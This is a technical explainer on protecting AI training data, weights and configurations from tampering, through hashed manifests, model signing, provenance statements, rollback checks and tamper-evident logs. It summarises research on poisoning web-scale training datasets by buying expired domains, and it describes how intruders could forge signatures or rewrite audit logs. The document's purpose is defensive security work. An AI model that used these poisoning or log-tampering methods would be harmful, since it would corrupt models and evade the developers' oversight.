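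Converting weights to another number format is harder to handle. Converting from bfloat16, a 16-bit format, to 32-bit numbers preserves every value but doubles each tensor's size in bytes and changes its hash. The checker can convert the approved tensors the same way and hash the result. Converting 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones rounds the values, so the output is a new artefact and needs its own manifest. The developer can confirm that the new weights came from the approved ones by rerunning the conversion with the same software and comparing hashes.

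Sampled fingerprints offer a quicker but weaker check. The modelDNA tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 GB, and compares the sampled weights with another model's. In one test, a heavily compressed copy of a model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model. This check can reveal that someone has swapped in an unrelated model, but it would miss an edit outside the sampled positions.

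Tensor hashes cover only the tensors, so they miss changes to the rest of a checkpoint file. Older PyTorch checkpoint files can contain code that runs when a program loads them, and an intruder could add such code without changing any weights. The developer should therefore keep file hashes for every approved layout and use tensor hashes to recognise the same weights in a new layout.

### Configurations and everything around them

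Two configuration files can have identical settings but different hashes, for example because one writes the learning rate as 0.00015 and the other as 1.5e-4, or because their lines are in a different order. The developer therefore converts the resolved configuration to a canonical form before hashing it, so that the same settings always produce the same text. The conversion sorts the setting names, writes numbers in one style, and removes comments and optional spaces. It must leave lists in their original order, because the order of a list, such as one of training stages, can affect the run.

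RFC 8785 defines a canonical form of JSON, a common text format for settings. It treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. Two different large random seeds could therefore produce the same text, so the developer should store seeds as strings of digits.

Some settings, such as the path to the data, legitimately differ between clusters. Leaving paths out of the hash would be risky, because an outdated path can lead a run to use last month's corpus. The developer can instead replace each path in the hashed configuration with the Merkle root of the artefact that should be there, and keep the real paths in a separate list for each cluster.

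A run also depends on files and values that are easy to overlook because they are tiny next to the corpus:

| Entry | What the manifest records | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser (the program and vocabulary that split text into tokens) | Hashes of its files and its software version | The same text becomes different tokens |
| Data order | The ordered list of shards, or the shuffling program's version and seed | The model sees some documents twice or not at all |
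| Random seeds | Every seed, as text | Starting weights and shuffling differ |
| Code version | The exact commit, plus a hash of any uncommitted edits | A setting keeps its value and acquires a new effect |
| Container image | The image's hash, not its label | A library behaves differently |

*OVIG* similarly groups the pieces into a task that the model's owner publishes before training starts. The task includes the Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps and the details needed for a replay. With one hash over all of these, nobody can pair an approved corpus with an unapproved tokeniser without being detected.

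### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

If a dataset is a list of web addresses, a hash of the list doesn't cover the images or documents at those addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how exposed such lists were in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. For each of ten image datasets, they found that a buyer could control at least 0.01% of the images by purchasing expired domains for less than $60 a year, the figure the NSA cites. They bought six domains per dataset and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned errors instead of images. In a separate simulation, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

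Only two of the ten datasets had cryptographic hashes of their images. For each of these, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that could check the hashes. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Those measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and some publishers have since acted on them. By May 2024, when the paper was revised, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, came with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular downloading tool, but users have to switch it on. However, three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

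Hash checks also discard a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023 and found that 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes a cryptographic hash just as tampering does. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture looks much the same, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

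The NSA recommends that publishers periodically download their own lists and remove or flag any item that has changed. It also points out that data crawled from the open web has no original curated version to attach hashes to. A developer can avoid much of the problem by downloading each item once, screening it, and hashing and storing the bytes received. The manifest then covers the data itself, and later changes on the web don't reach the clusters.

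### Storage that keeps hashes or versions

Content-addressed storage already does part of this work by using the hash of a file's contents as the file's address, so different contents have different addresses. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face's use of this approach, mainly to avoid storing the same data twice. Hugging Face's system divides files into chunks at points that depend on the content, so inserting a few bytes near the start affects only nearby chunks. With fixed-size chunks, the insertion would shift every later boundary.

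Data-versioning systems keep a history of named versions, usually with a message and an author for each. They resemble a change log, but only for writes that pass through them:

| System | What it records | Writes it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Content-addressed store | Each distinct content, under its hash | Bytes altered on the disks beneath it, until a program reads and rehashes them |
| Git LFS (large files alongside a code repository) | The SHA-256 hash of each file in a commit | Edits to a checked-out copy that nobody commits |
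| DVC (data versions tracked through Git) | A hash of each tracked file, MD5 by default | Edits that preserve a file's size and date, because it may reuse the old hash |
| lakeFS (versioning in front of an object store) | Commits made through lakeFS | Writes made directly to the underlying bucket |
| S3 versioning | Every version written after someone turns it on | Any write outside the bucket; a version ID also isn't a hash of the contents |

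None of them detects an engineer replacing a staged shard on a training machine's local disk. A content-addressed store can also have labels, such as "approved", that can be reassigned to different content, so the manifest should contain the address itself.

These systems usually treat a checkpoint as plain bytes. ModelPack, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's specification for distributing models in the same format as container images, treats model files as opaque binaries and includes only part of their metadata (CNCF, 2025). A re-sharded checkpoint would get a new hash there too, and the developer would still need to record the tensor hashes separately.

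### How manifests go wrong

The most common gap in a manifest is an omitted file, such as a tokeniser that an engineer forgot to list or a file that a script skipped because its name starts with a dot. Extra files in the directory are just as much of a problem. If the training program loads every file in a directory, an intruder can add a new shard without changing the approved ones. A checker that only verifies the files listed in the manifest will miss the new shard, so it must also report any file that isn't listed.

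The developer may also create the manifest after a change has already happened. The change can even happen before the developer receives the data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that edits made just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could have reached 6.5% of English articles.

Comparing a manifest's entries with each other sometimes reveals that files were already wrong when they were hashed. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of openly released models with checkpoints from throughout training, and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash, since training changes the weights. This check revealed a corrupted series for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, in which files labelled as different training steps were identical. Checking those files against a manifest built from them would have missed the error, because every hash would have matched. Hashing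 data as soon as it arrives, and comparing the hashes with the supplier's own where they exist, shortens the period in which such errors can be introduced.

Legitimate updates can also trigger false alarms. After Wednesday's email filter, 312 shards no longer match the old manifest. If nobody issues a new one, the checker will raise 312 alarms on every cluster that has the filtered files, and engineers will soon learn to ignore them. The release service should therefore write the filtered shards under new names, publish a new manifest that refers to the previous one, and only then tell the clusters to switch. The developer should also keep the old manifests, so that the checker can report a cluster that still matches release 13 as out of date rather than tampered with.

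The release service should start from the old manifest, replace only the 312 entries in the change record, and recompute the Merkle root, which takes at most 5,616 hashes above the leaves. It can then hash the origin and compare the result with the new manifest to expose any unrecorded change. Rescanning the disk is the easiest way to produce the new manifest, but if another shard changed without a record that week, its new hash would enter the manifest along with the other 312.

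## Signing the manifest and recording who made each artefact

A manifest is useful only if an intruder can't rewrite it along with the data, so the release service signs it and each cluster checks the signature before relying on the hashes.

The developer can sign the manifest using an existing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a whole set of files, such as weights, configurations, tokenisers and datasets. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

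### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The signing program hashes every file in a directory. It can also hash very large files in pieces, so that several processors share the work. It then writes a signature file with three layers, which look like this in simplified form:

```
bundle
  verification material:  a public key, certificates, or a certificate and a log entry
  envelope
    signature:            covers the whole statement below
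    statement
      type:               model signature
      files:              model-001.safetensors   7c19...
                          tokenizer.json          a04e...
                          config.json             58d2...
```

The innermost layer is a statement in the in-toto format, an open standard for making claims about software. The statement identifies the files it describes by their hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and a bundle around that adds the material needed to check the signature. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), that material depends on how the signer holds the key.

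The verifier first checks the signature against a key or identity that the developer has configured as trusted. It must not trust a key just because it is in the bundle, since an intruder could sign an altered model with a new key and include it. The verifier then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models by deleting `config.json` after signing, which makes verification fail.

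Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing the manifest, because someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokeniser from another without invalidating any signature.

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the project's Python package can hash files or pieces of files, but not tensors. The signature will therefore fail to verify on a checkpoint that a cluster has split into different files. To check such a copy, the developer should put the tensor hashes in a file that the signature covers.

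### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the choice determines what an intruder would have to steal.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What an intruder needs in order to sign | What the developer does after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The public key | The private key, or access to a program that uses it | Sends every verifier a new public key and signs the good manifests again |
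| Organisation's certificates | The organisation's root certificate | One signer's private key, or control of the office that issues certificates | Revokes that signer's certificate and issues a new one |
| Sigstore | The expected login identity and the login provider | Brief control of the account or the automated job | Secures the account and blocks the suspect signatures |

A long-lived key is the simplest to set up, but someone who copies it can keep signing with it until the copying is noticed. Hardware signing devices, which the Python package also supports, can keep the private key from leaving the device. An intruder who controls an account with access to the device can still use the device to sign.

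If the organisation issues a certificate for each signer's key, it can replace one key without updating every cluster. However, a verifier that checks only which root a certificate comes from will accept any signer under that root. If the company's website team has a certificate from the same root, it could sign a corpus and the verifier would accept it. Using a separate root for releases avoids this.

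Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. A person or an automated job logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as lasting only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log, so verifiers can accept the signature after the certificate has expired. Developers can also check the log for unexpected signatures.

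The signing identity can be an automated job instead of a person. In GitHub Actions, for example, the identity includes the path of the workflow file and the branch it ran from. Anyone who can edit that file on that branch can change what the job signs, so the developer has to protect the branch as carefully as a signing key.

Entries in Sigstore's public log reveal who is signing. A developer that wants to keep its releases private can run its own Sigstore instance, which the package has supported since version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. But the developer's administrators then control the certificate authority and the log, so they shouldn't also sign.

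### Which organisations sign models

The Python package reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Its developers described that version as stable, but its listing labels the package as alpha software. Version 1.1.1, which Sigstore released in October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, also lists a technical preview that Red Hat updated in April 2026.

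NVIDIA has the most extensive documented use of model signing. It has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal a change made between training and signing.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signed each model during upload with the uploader's login identity. Access rules determined who could sign for an organisation. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and tells users to expect the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. That identifies IBM as the signer, but IBM would need its own records to find out which employee or job used the account.

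### Signing datasets and configurations

OMS hashes files regardless of their content, so the developer can also use it to sign a corpus. The project began with models, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents dataset signatures as the next step.

The developer can sign a small directory containing the manifest instead of the corpus. To sign the corpus, the tool would have to read all 200 TB, and it would have to read them again for each verification. With a signed manifest, a cluster can check one shard against it without reading the other 199,999. The tool's success message will apply only to the manifest, so another program has to compare the shards with it and report any extra files.

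The developer signs the canonical form of a configuration's resolved settings. The launcher should compare each run's actual settings with the signed ones, because verifying only the approved file would miss the doubled learning rate on cluster B.

Requiring approval for every small experiment would slow research. The developer could let engineers sign their own experimental configurations, as long as no checkpoint from such a run can be released or used as the starting point for a release.

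### Linking artefacts with provenance statements

An OMS signature covers an artefact's contents but not how someone produced it. A provenance statement adds the inputs, the process and the identity that ran it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software production, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends the same envelope and in-toto statement that OMS uses, but the statement contains a different type of claim.

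In the running example, three statements link the unfiltered corpus to the weights that the developer deploys. For deployment, the developer converts the 1.4 TB checkpoint to one byte per parameter, which gives 700 GB:

```
1. output:   corpus-14, root c41d...
   inputs:   corpus-13, root 5be0...
   process:  email filter, code commit 3f2c...
   signer:   data pipeline

2. output:   checkpoint-14, root d7e0...
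   inputs:   corpus-14, root c41d...; configuration, hash 08fa...
   process:  training run 512, container image b916...
   signer:   training service

3. output:   deployed-14, root 6b35...
   inputs:   checkpoint-14, root d7e0...
   process:  conversion to 8-bit numbers, code commit 90ac...
   signer:   deployment pipeline
```

An auditor starts by hashing the deployed weights and finding the statement that lists that hash as its output. That statement's input, d7e0..., is the output of the second statement, whose corpus is the output of the first. If the second statement listed 5be0... as its corpus instead, the auditor would know that the run used the unfiltered text, even if every signature was valid.

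The names don't affect this search, because anyone can name a file "checkpoint-14". The links depend on the hashes, so all three signers have to use the Merkle root from the developer's manifest, which may differ from the root a signing tool computes.

Each statement is still only its signer's claim. If someone replaced shard 41,207 on a training machine's local disk, the training service could mistakenly report corpus-14 as its input. Recording the data the run actually read prevents this error. Rerunning the filter or the conversion can check the statements from those pipelines, but repeating the training run takes far more compute.

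The OMS package doesn't yet produce these statements. A separate project from the same developers generates SLSA provenance for models, but only through GitHub's automation service or Google Cloud. A developer that trains on its own clusters would have to build provenance generation into its training service.

### Recommendations from governments and industry

In their joint government guidance on AI data security, the NSA and its partners recommend keeping a continuous record of provenance by signing each revision and maintaining a signed, append-only database of data changes. Each lasting update becomes a new entry that documents what changed. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before a training run uses the database and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the database for modifications.

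The guidance also recommends signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. The OMS package's instructions for hardware devices require elliptic-curve keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break. A developer that creates OMS signatures with such a device therefore can't yet follow both, and should plan to re-sign its long-lived manifests with a newer algorithm.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, focuses on models. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as possible after its creation, because an insider could alter it between training and publication, and verifying it immediately before loading it. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. A developer first signs each model, then links signatures to show which artefacts came from which, and finally adds detailed provenance that software can check against company policy.

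CoSAI expects the same approach to work for datasets "once the software components are in place", and it lets each organisation choose the exact points for signing and verification. The government guidance has little on weights and almost nothing on training configurations. It is meant to stop any single party from manipulating data undetected, but it doesn't require a second person to approve a revision. Neither document explains how to reject an older version that still has a valid signature.

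### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to a particular identity approved these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the contents were sound, because the release service would sign a corpus poisoned before approval just as it would sign a clean one.

For this reason, NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, on signing the instructions and scripts that AI agents use, puts signing after scanning and review, and warns that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". CoSAI also notes that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can sign its test results as a separate claim, but a verifier must then decide whether to trust the tester.

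### A compromised signing service

An intruder who controls the release service can, without stealing its key, get it to sign a manifest with an altered shard. Every cluster will then accept the altered shard as approved.

The intruders in the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020, altered the company's network-management software while SolarWinds was building it, and the company's own process signed the result. CoSAI cites the breach to illustrate the risk of leaked signing keys, but locking the key in a hardware device would not have stopped these intruders.

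A safer release service signs a manifest only if it matches the one the service derives from the previous release and the approved change record. A separate monitor compares every signature in the log with the list of approved releases and raises an alarm if a signature has no matching release. Sigstore likewise advises signers to watch its log for entries under their own identity.

A short-lived certificate has usually expired by the time anyone finds a fraudulent signature made with it, so revoking the certificate achieves nothing, and the log entry keeps the signature valid. The developer therefore needs to plan for recovery by keeping a signed list of rejected manifests that every verifier checks. If the developer can't tell which signatures are fraudulent, it can reject everything the signing service signed after the break-in and approve the good manifests again.

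### An older signed version put back

Suppose an intruder on cluster B restores the 312 unfiltered shards together with the manifest and signature for corpus-13. The shards match the manifest and the signature is genuine, so an ordinary check passes.

The verifier can prevent someone from substituting an older signed model only if it has the expected version to check against. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user finds the model's version tag inside a software container and downloads the signature for that tag. The example uses a container labelled "latest". If someone moved that label back to an older container, the user could find the older tag, download the older model and verify it successfully.

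The developer should give each manifest a release number, and each cluster should refuse any number lower than the highest it has accepted. The cluster's administrators shouldn't be able to reset that number, so the developer should keep a copy outside the cluster. A new cluster has no earlier number to compare with, so the release service can publish a short signed notice that corpus-14 is current, valid for perhaps a week. A cluster that can't get a fresh notice should not start new runs, because an intruder may be withholding updates. The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software updates, combines version numbers and expiry dates in this way.

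Sometimes the developer does want the old data back, for example because the filter damaged the text. It should then publish the contents of corpus-13 as corpus-15, with a new approval, so that the clusters can accept the old data without an exception to their rule.

### Unsigned files and checks that don't block

A signature check has to catch extra files, just as a manifest check does, because an extra file in a model directory might be a script that the loading program runs automatically. NVIDIA expects strict verification to fail if anyone adds a file after signing. The OMS package has had an option to ignore unsigned files since version 1.1.0, but NVIDIA advises against using that option for production releases without a documented reason.

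Excluding files when signing has a similar effect. The package leaves out files related to Git, the version-control system, by default. According to Sigstore, it can also record in the signature which files the signer excluded, then skip them during verification. Someone could later change an excluded file without causing verification to fail. The developer should review the exclusions as part of the approval, and the training program should load only files on the signed list.

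A check can also find a mismatch and let the run start anyway. When verification failed, an early version of the OMS command-line tool also reported success and returned a success exit code. A launcher that relied on that code would have started training with the altered files. Sigstore fixed the fault in version 1.0.1.

The launcher should refuse to start a run unless verification succeeds, and it should treat a missing signature as a failure. An engineer can test this by changing one byte in a copy of a signed artefact and trying to launch a run with it. The developer should repeat the test whenever it updates the verification tool or the launcher. The developer will probably also need an emergency override, which should require two people and leave a record.

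### Separating storage, signing and approval

The release service can also require two people to approve each release. The engineer who ran Wednesday's email filter proposes corpus-14, and a colleague reviews the filter's code, the list of 312 shards and a sample of the text before and after filtering. Both sign the root c41d..., and the release service adds its own signature only if it has two valid approvals from different people.

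The reviewer can't judge a release from its root, which is 64 characters of hexadecimal text. A program on a separate machine should compute the root from the files the reviewer has examined. Otherwise, a compromised release service could show the reviewer a harmless list of files and request a signature on the root of a different list.

Two approvals also don't help if both come from one person with two accounts, or from an engineer and an AI agent that the engineer controls. The service should count people rather than credentials and exclude agents from approving.

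Checkpoints need a lighter rule because a training run may save one every hour. The training service can sign each one automatically. Two people then need to approve only the checkpoints that the developer will deploy or use to start another run.

Storage administrators should have no access to signing keys, since anyone with both kinds of access could replace a shard and sign the replacement. Likewise, the people who approve releases shouldn't be able to write to the replicas.

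With Sigstore, the developer also has to restrict the administrators of its login system, because anyone who can reset an engineer's password may be able to sign as that engineer. It has to restrict whoever chooses which identities the verifiers trust, too, because an administrator with full control of cluster B could add a new trusted key there, or switch the check off, without touching the release service. The developer should keep the verifiers' settings under the security team's control and run a second check from a machine that cluster B's administrators can't change.

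## Keeping a change log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Release numbers stop cluster B from accepting corpus-13 again, even if an intruder deletes the record of Wednesday's email filter. But the developer also relies on the log for events that have no signed manifest, such as transfers, command-line overrides and emergency approvals. For those events, it needs to be able to detect any edit or deletion in the log.

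Many logs are append-only merely because the program that writes them has no delete function. For example, the software described in *memorywire* (2026), which manages the stored memories of AI agents, adds rows to an audit table and never changes or removes them. But the table is in an ordinary database file, so anyone who can write to that file can delete rows with another program. The planned next version would link each row to the previous one by a hash and regularly export the log to storage that does not allow deletions.

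### Chaining the entries

A hash chain stores a value with each entry that depends on that entry and all the earlier ones:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ entry_i)
```

H is a hash function, as before, and h0 is a fixed starting value. The developer's log might begin like this, with the values shortened:

```
1  approve corpus-13, root 5be0...            h1 = 91d2...
2  email filter, new hashes of 312 shards     h2 = 3ac7...
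3  approve corpus-14, root c41d...            h3 = e805...
4  copy corpus-14 to cluster B                h4 = 6f1b...
```

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 so that it lists only 311 shards. A checker that recomputes the chain gets 77e4... for h2, finds 3ac7... in the file and reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the intruder replaces h2 with 77e4..., the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the stored h3 still depends on the old h2. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also causes a mismatch.

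But the calculation uses no secret, so the intruder can also recompute h3 and h4 with a short script, making the whole chain valid again. Its last value, called the head, is now b250... instead of 6f1b..., and only someone who kept the old head can detect the change. The developer should therefore often copy the head and the number of entries, about 40 bytes in all, to a place where the log's administrators cannot write. An intruder can still rewrite entries added since the last copy unnoticed.

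Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a chain of this kind in a small Python library that records the steps of AI-assisted work. The test programs edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, with 500 random trials of each. The checker flagged all 2,000 changes, which Nakrani notes is the mathematically expected result. None of the tests recomputed the whole chain. Nakrani acknowledges that an intruder who did this would escape detection unless a copy of the head was kept elsewhere. The paper leaves external storage of the head to future work, so developers who adopt the library would have to add it themselves.

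### Erasing old keys

A message authentication code, or MAC, protects entries written between copies of the head. It is like a hash, but computing it requires a secret key. If the logging machine adds a MAC to each entry, an intruder without the key can't recompute the chain. But the machine needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this by replacing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted server start with the same secret key. For entry 4, the machine then does the following:

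```
chain value:  h4 = H(h3 ‖ entry 4)
tag:          t4 = MAC(k4, h4)
next key:     k5 = H(k4), then erase k4
```

Nobody can run H backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 4 and finds k5 cannot work out k4 or any earlier key, and therefore cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first four entries. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted server has the starting key, so it can derive all the later keys and check every tag.

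After the break-in, the intruder can write false entries with valid tags. An intruder who gets in before the machine has replaced k4 can also forge entry 4. The machine must erase the old keys completely, because an intruder could recover them from a backup or a saved snapshot of the machine's memory.

On the training machines, the developer relies on Linux's audit log. Many audit systems queue events before processing them, so an intruder who gains root access quickly enough can alter the events that record the break-in while they are still in the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a logger called Nitro that updates its tag inside the Linux kernel as soon as an event occurs. By the time the intruder has root access, the machine has already overwritten the key it used for the update. Nitro uses eBPF, a way to load small, checked programs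 into a running kernel. Two earlier systems required a modified kernel, which would take considerable work to maintain on thousands of training machines.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that logging machines exchange chain values and record them. If cluster A logs cluster B's latest chain value every hour, an intruder who rewrites cluster B's log will leave it inconsistent with the values in cluster A's log.

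### Cutting off the end

A hash chain remains valid when entries are removed from its end. If an intruder deletes entries 3 and 4 from a four-entry log, the first two entries and their hash values still pass every check. To detect the deletion, the developer needs evidence from outside the remaining entries that the log was once longer. A copied head with an entry count of four is enough, because the log now has only two entries.

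Evolving keys also help detect a shortened log. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 2 needs key k3 to write a new entry 3, but the machine now holds only k5. Schneier and Kelsey also have the machine finish each log with a closing entry and then erase the last key. Without k3, the intruder cannot forge a closing entry as entry 3 either. The trusted server will detect the deletion the next time the machine contacts it. If the machine never makes contact, this check won't reveal the deletion, so a missed contact should itself raise an alarm.

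Some loggers keep a single running tag that covers every entry so far. If someone deletes the latest entries, the shortened log won't match the current tag, but it will match the tag computed when the log was that length. Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stores its tags in readable form beside the entries. An intruder can cut the log back to, say, entry 2 and replace the current tag with the one saved there. Nitro saves tags only occasionally and encrypts them.

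### Checking a long log with a short proof

Hash chains are tedious to audit because an auditor who knows only the head needs data about every later entry to confirm that an old one is in the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 MB in a log of 80 million events. Their design needed about 3 KB. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree that grows with the log, and the operator signs a new root whenever it adds an entry. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify almost the same tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

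Suppose the developer's log has grown to seven entries, and L1 to L7 are their hashes:

```
L12  = H(L1 ‖ L2)     L34 = H(L3 ‖ L4)     L56 = H(L5 ‖ L6)
L1-4 = H(L12 ‖ L34)   L5-7 = H(L56 ‖ L7)
root7 = H(L1-4 ‖ L5-7)
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log and works like the proof that a shard belongs to the corpus. For entry 4, the log supplies L3, L12 and L5-7, which the auditor combines with L4 to recompute root7.

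A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries:

```
root3 = H(L12 ‖ L3)
```

The log now supplies four hashes: L3, L4, L12 and L5-7. The auditor makes two calculations with them:

1. Combine L12 and L3. The result must equal the saved root3.
2. Combine L3 and L4 to get L34, L12 and L34 to get L1-4, and L1-4 and L5-7. The result must equal the new root7.

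Both calculations use the same L12 and L3, so both roots cover the same first three entries. If the operator had removed the email filter's record from second place, L12 would have changed, and nobody could find four hashes that satisfy both calculations. The auditor needs only the four hashes, which take up 128 bytes, and never sees the entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

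The log must also hash entries and pairs of hashes differently. Otherwise, someone could present two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as if they were an entry. Certificate Transparency prevents this by adding the byte 0x00 to the front of an entry, and 0x01 to the front of a pair, before hashing.

Schneier and Kelsey's method assumes that the logging machine is trustworthy until someone breaks into it, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. Their design therefore suits a developer worried about its own administrators, but it needs regular audits, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can alter the entries beneath it. Whoever adds an entry should pass the signed root to an auditor immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. Auditors can check a random sample of roots, since this will eventually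 catch an operator who tampers regularly.

Crosby and Wallach's tree can also prove that a search result is complete. For example, the developer could flag every emergency override when logging it. Each branch of the tree carries a flag if any entry below it has one, and the hashes cover the flags. An auditor who asks for all overrides gets the flagged entries, plus proof that the branches left out contain no flagged entries.

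### Showing different logs to different readers

A dishonest operator can show the clusters a log that contains an unauthorised release, corpus-15, and show the auditors a second log that omits it. Both logs grow properly and both sets of readers receive valid proofs, so nobody notices unless the clusters and auditors compare roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat Certificate Transparency's auditing in this way. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

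To remedy this, readers can keep exchanging the roots they receive, or the operator can publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper. Log witnesses, independent parties that countersign the log's state, are more convenient because readers don't have to contact each other.

*tlog witness*, a specification from the C2SP project, describes the procedure:

1. The log produces a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of its name, number of entries and root.
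2. It sends the checkpoint to each witness with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness saw.
3. The witness checks the proof, remembers the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time.
4. The log gives readers the checkpoint with the witnesses' signatures attached.

If a witness has already signed the clusters' version of the log, the operator cannot produce a consistency proof for the auditors' version, so an honest witness won't sign that version. The time in the signature also limits backdating, because an entry added on Friday cannot be in a checkpoint that a witness signed on Wednesday.

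*tlog cosignature*, a companion specification, recommends that readers require several of these signatures to protect against split logs. Suppose the developer picks four witnesses, and its clusters and auditors accept a checkpoint only if three have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so the operator could get two conflicting versions of the log accepted only if at least two witnesses signed both. If the developer instead required two signatures from three witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough.

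Witness signatures work only if the clusters and auditors use the same list of witnesses. If each group has its own list, the operator can show each group a different version of the log. A new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with, so its first signature is weak evidence that the log is unaltered.

Anyone who obtains two contradictory checkpoints has lasting evidence against the operator, because both carry the log's signature. *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing a checkpoint unless a consistency proof can connect it to the log's earlier ones.

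### Where to keep the log

The developer can combine several of the following options:

| Option | Whom readers must trust | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest files from a cloud provider | The provider, which records the events and holds the signing key | Nothing; the provider already has the events |
| Write-once storage | Whoever enforces the lock, and the program that delivers the entries | Nothing beyond what the storage provider can see |
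| Private transparency log | Enough of the witnesses; without witnesses, the developer's own log operator | Witnesses learn how fast the log grows and see some hashes |
| Public transparency log | Enough of its witnesses, or its operator if it has none | Everyone can read the entries, including who signed and when |

Cloud digests take the least work. Once the developer turns on validation, CloudTrail writes a digest file every hour with the name and hash of each log file it delivered. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest also includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain. Because AWS signs them with its own key, an administrator with full control of the bucket can delete a log file but cannot forge a digest that omits it. CloudTrail writes a digest even for an hour with no activity, so if an intruder deletes the last six hours of logs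 and digests, the missing digests reveal the deletion. Huawei Cloud documents a very similar scheme for its audit service.

AWS creates no digests for log files delivered while validation is turned off. When validation resumes, a new chain starts, and its first digest has empty fields where the previous digest's details would be. The security team should therefore treat an unexpected starting digest as an alarm. If someone stops logging, AWS delivers a final digest that covers events up to the stop command. A wrong bucket setting can also make digests arrive late or out of order, so the chain looks broken for a while. An investigator should check CloudTrail's delivery errors before suspecting an intruder.

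AWS's checking command detects changed or deleted log and digest files, but AWS notes that it validates only log files that a digest refers to. The command would not report an error for a forged log file added to the bucket, so a program that reads the logs should ignore any file without a digest entry.

Digests make a deletion visible but don't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can, and that prevention requires hardware such as write-once discs or paper. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record. Today the developer would more likely use S3's Object Lock. In its compliance mode, no user of the account, including the root user, can delete a locked version before the retention period ends, while governance mode lets users with a special permission do so. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail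 log file integrity* recommends a milder safeguard for digests, MFA Delete, which requires a second login factor for permanent deletions.

Write-once storage keeps whatever arrives, including false entries. An intruder can change an entry before the logging program uploads it, or stop the upload. Write-once storage does work well with a Merkle tree, though. Crosby and Wallach show that each hash in their tree becomes final once the branch beneath it is full, so the log can write its tree to such storage in a fixed order without rewriting earlier hashes.

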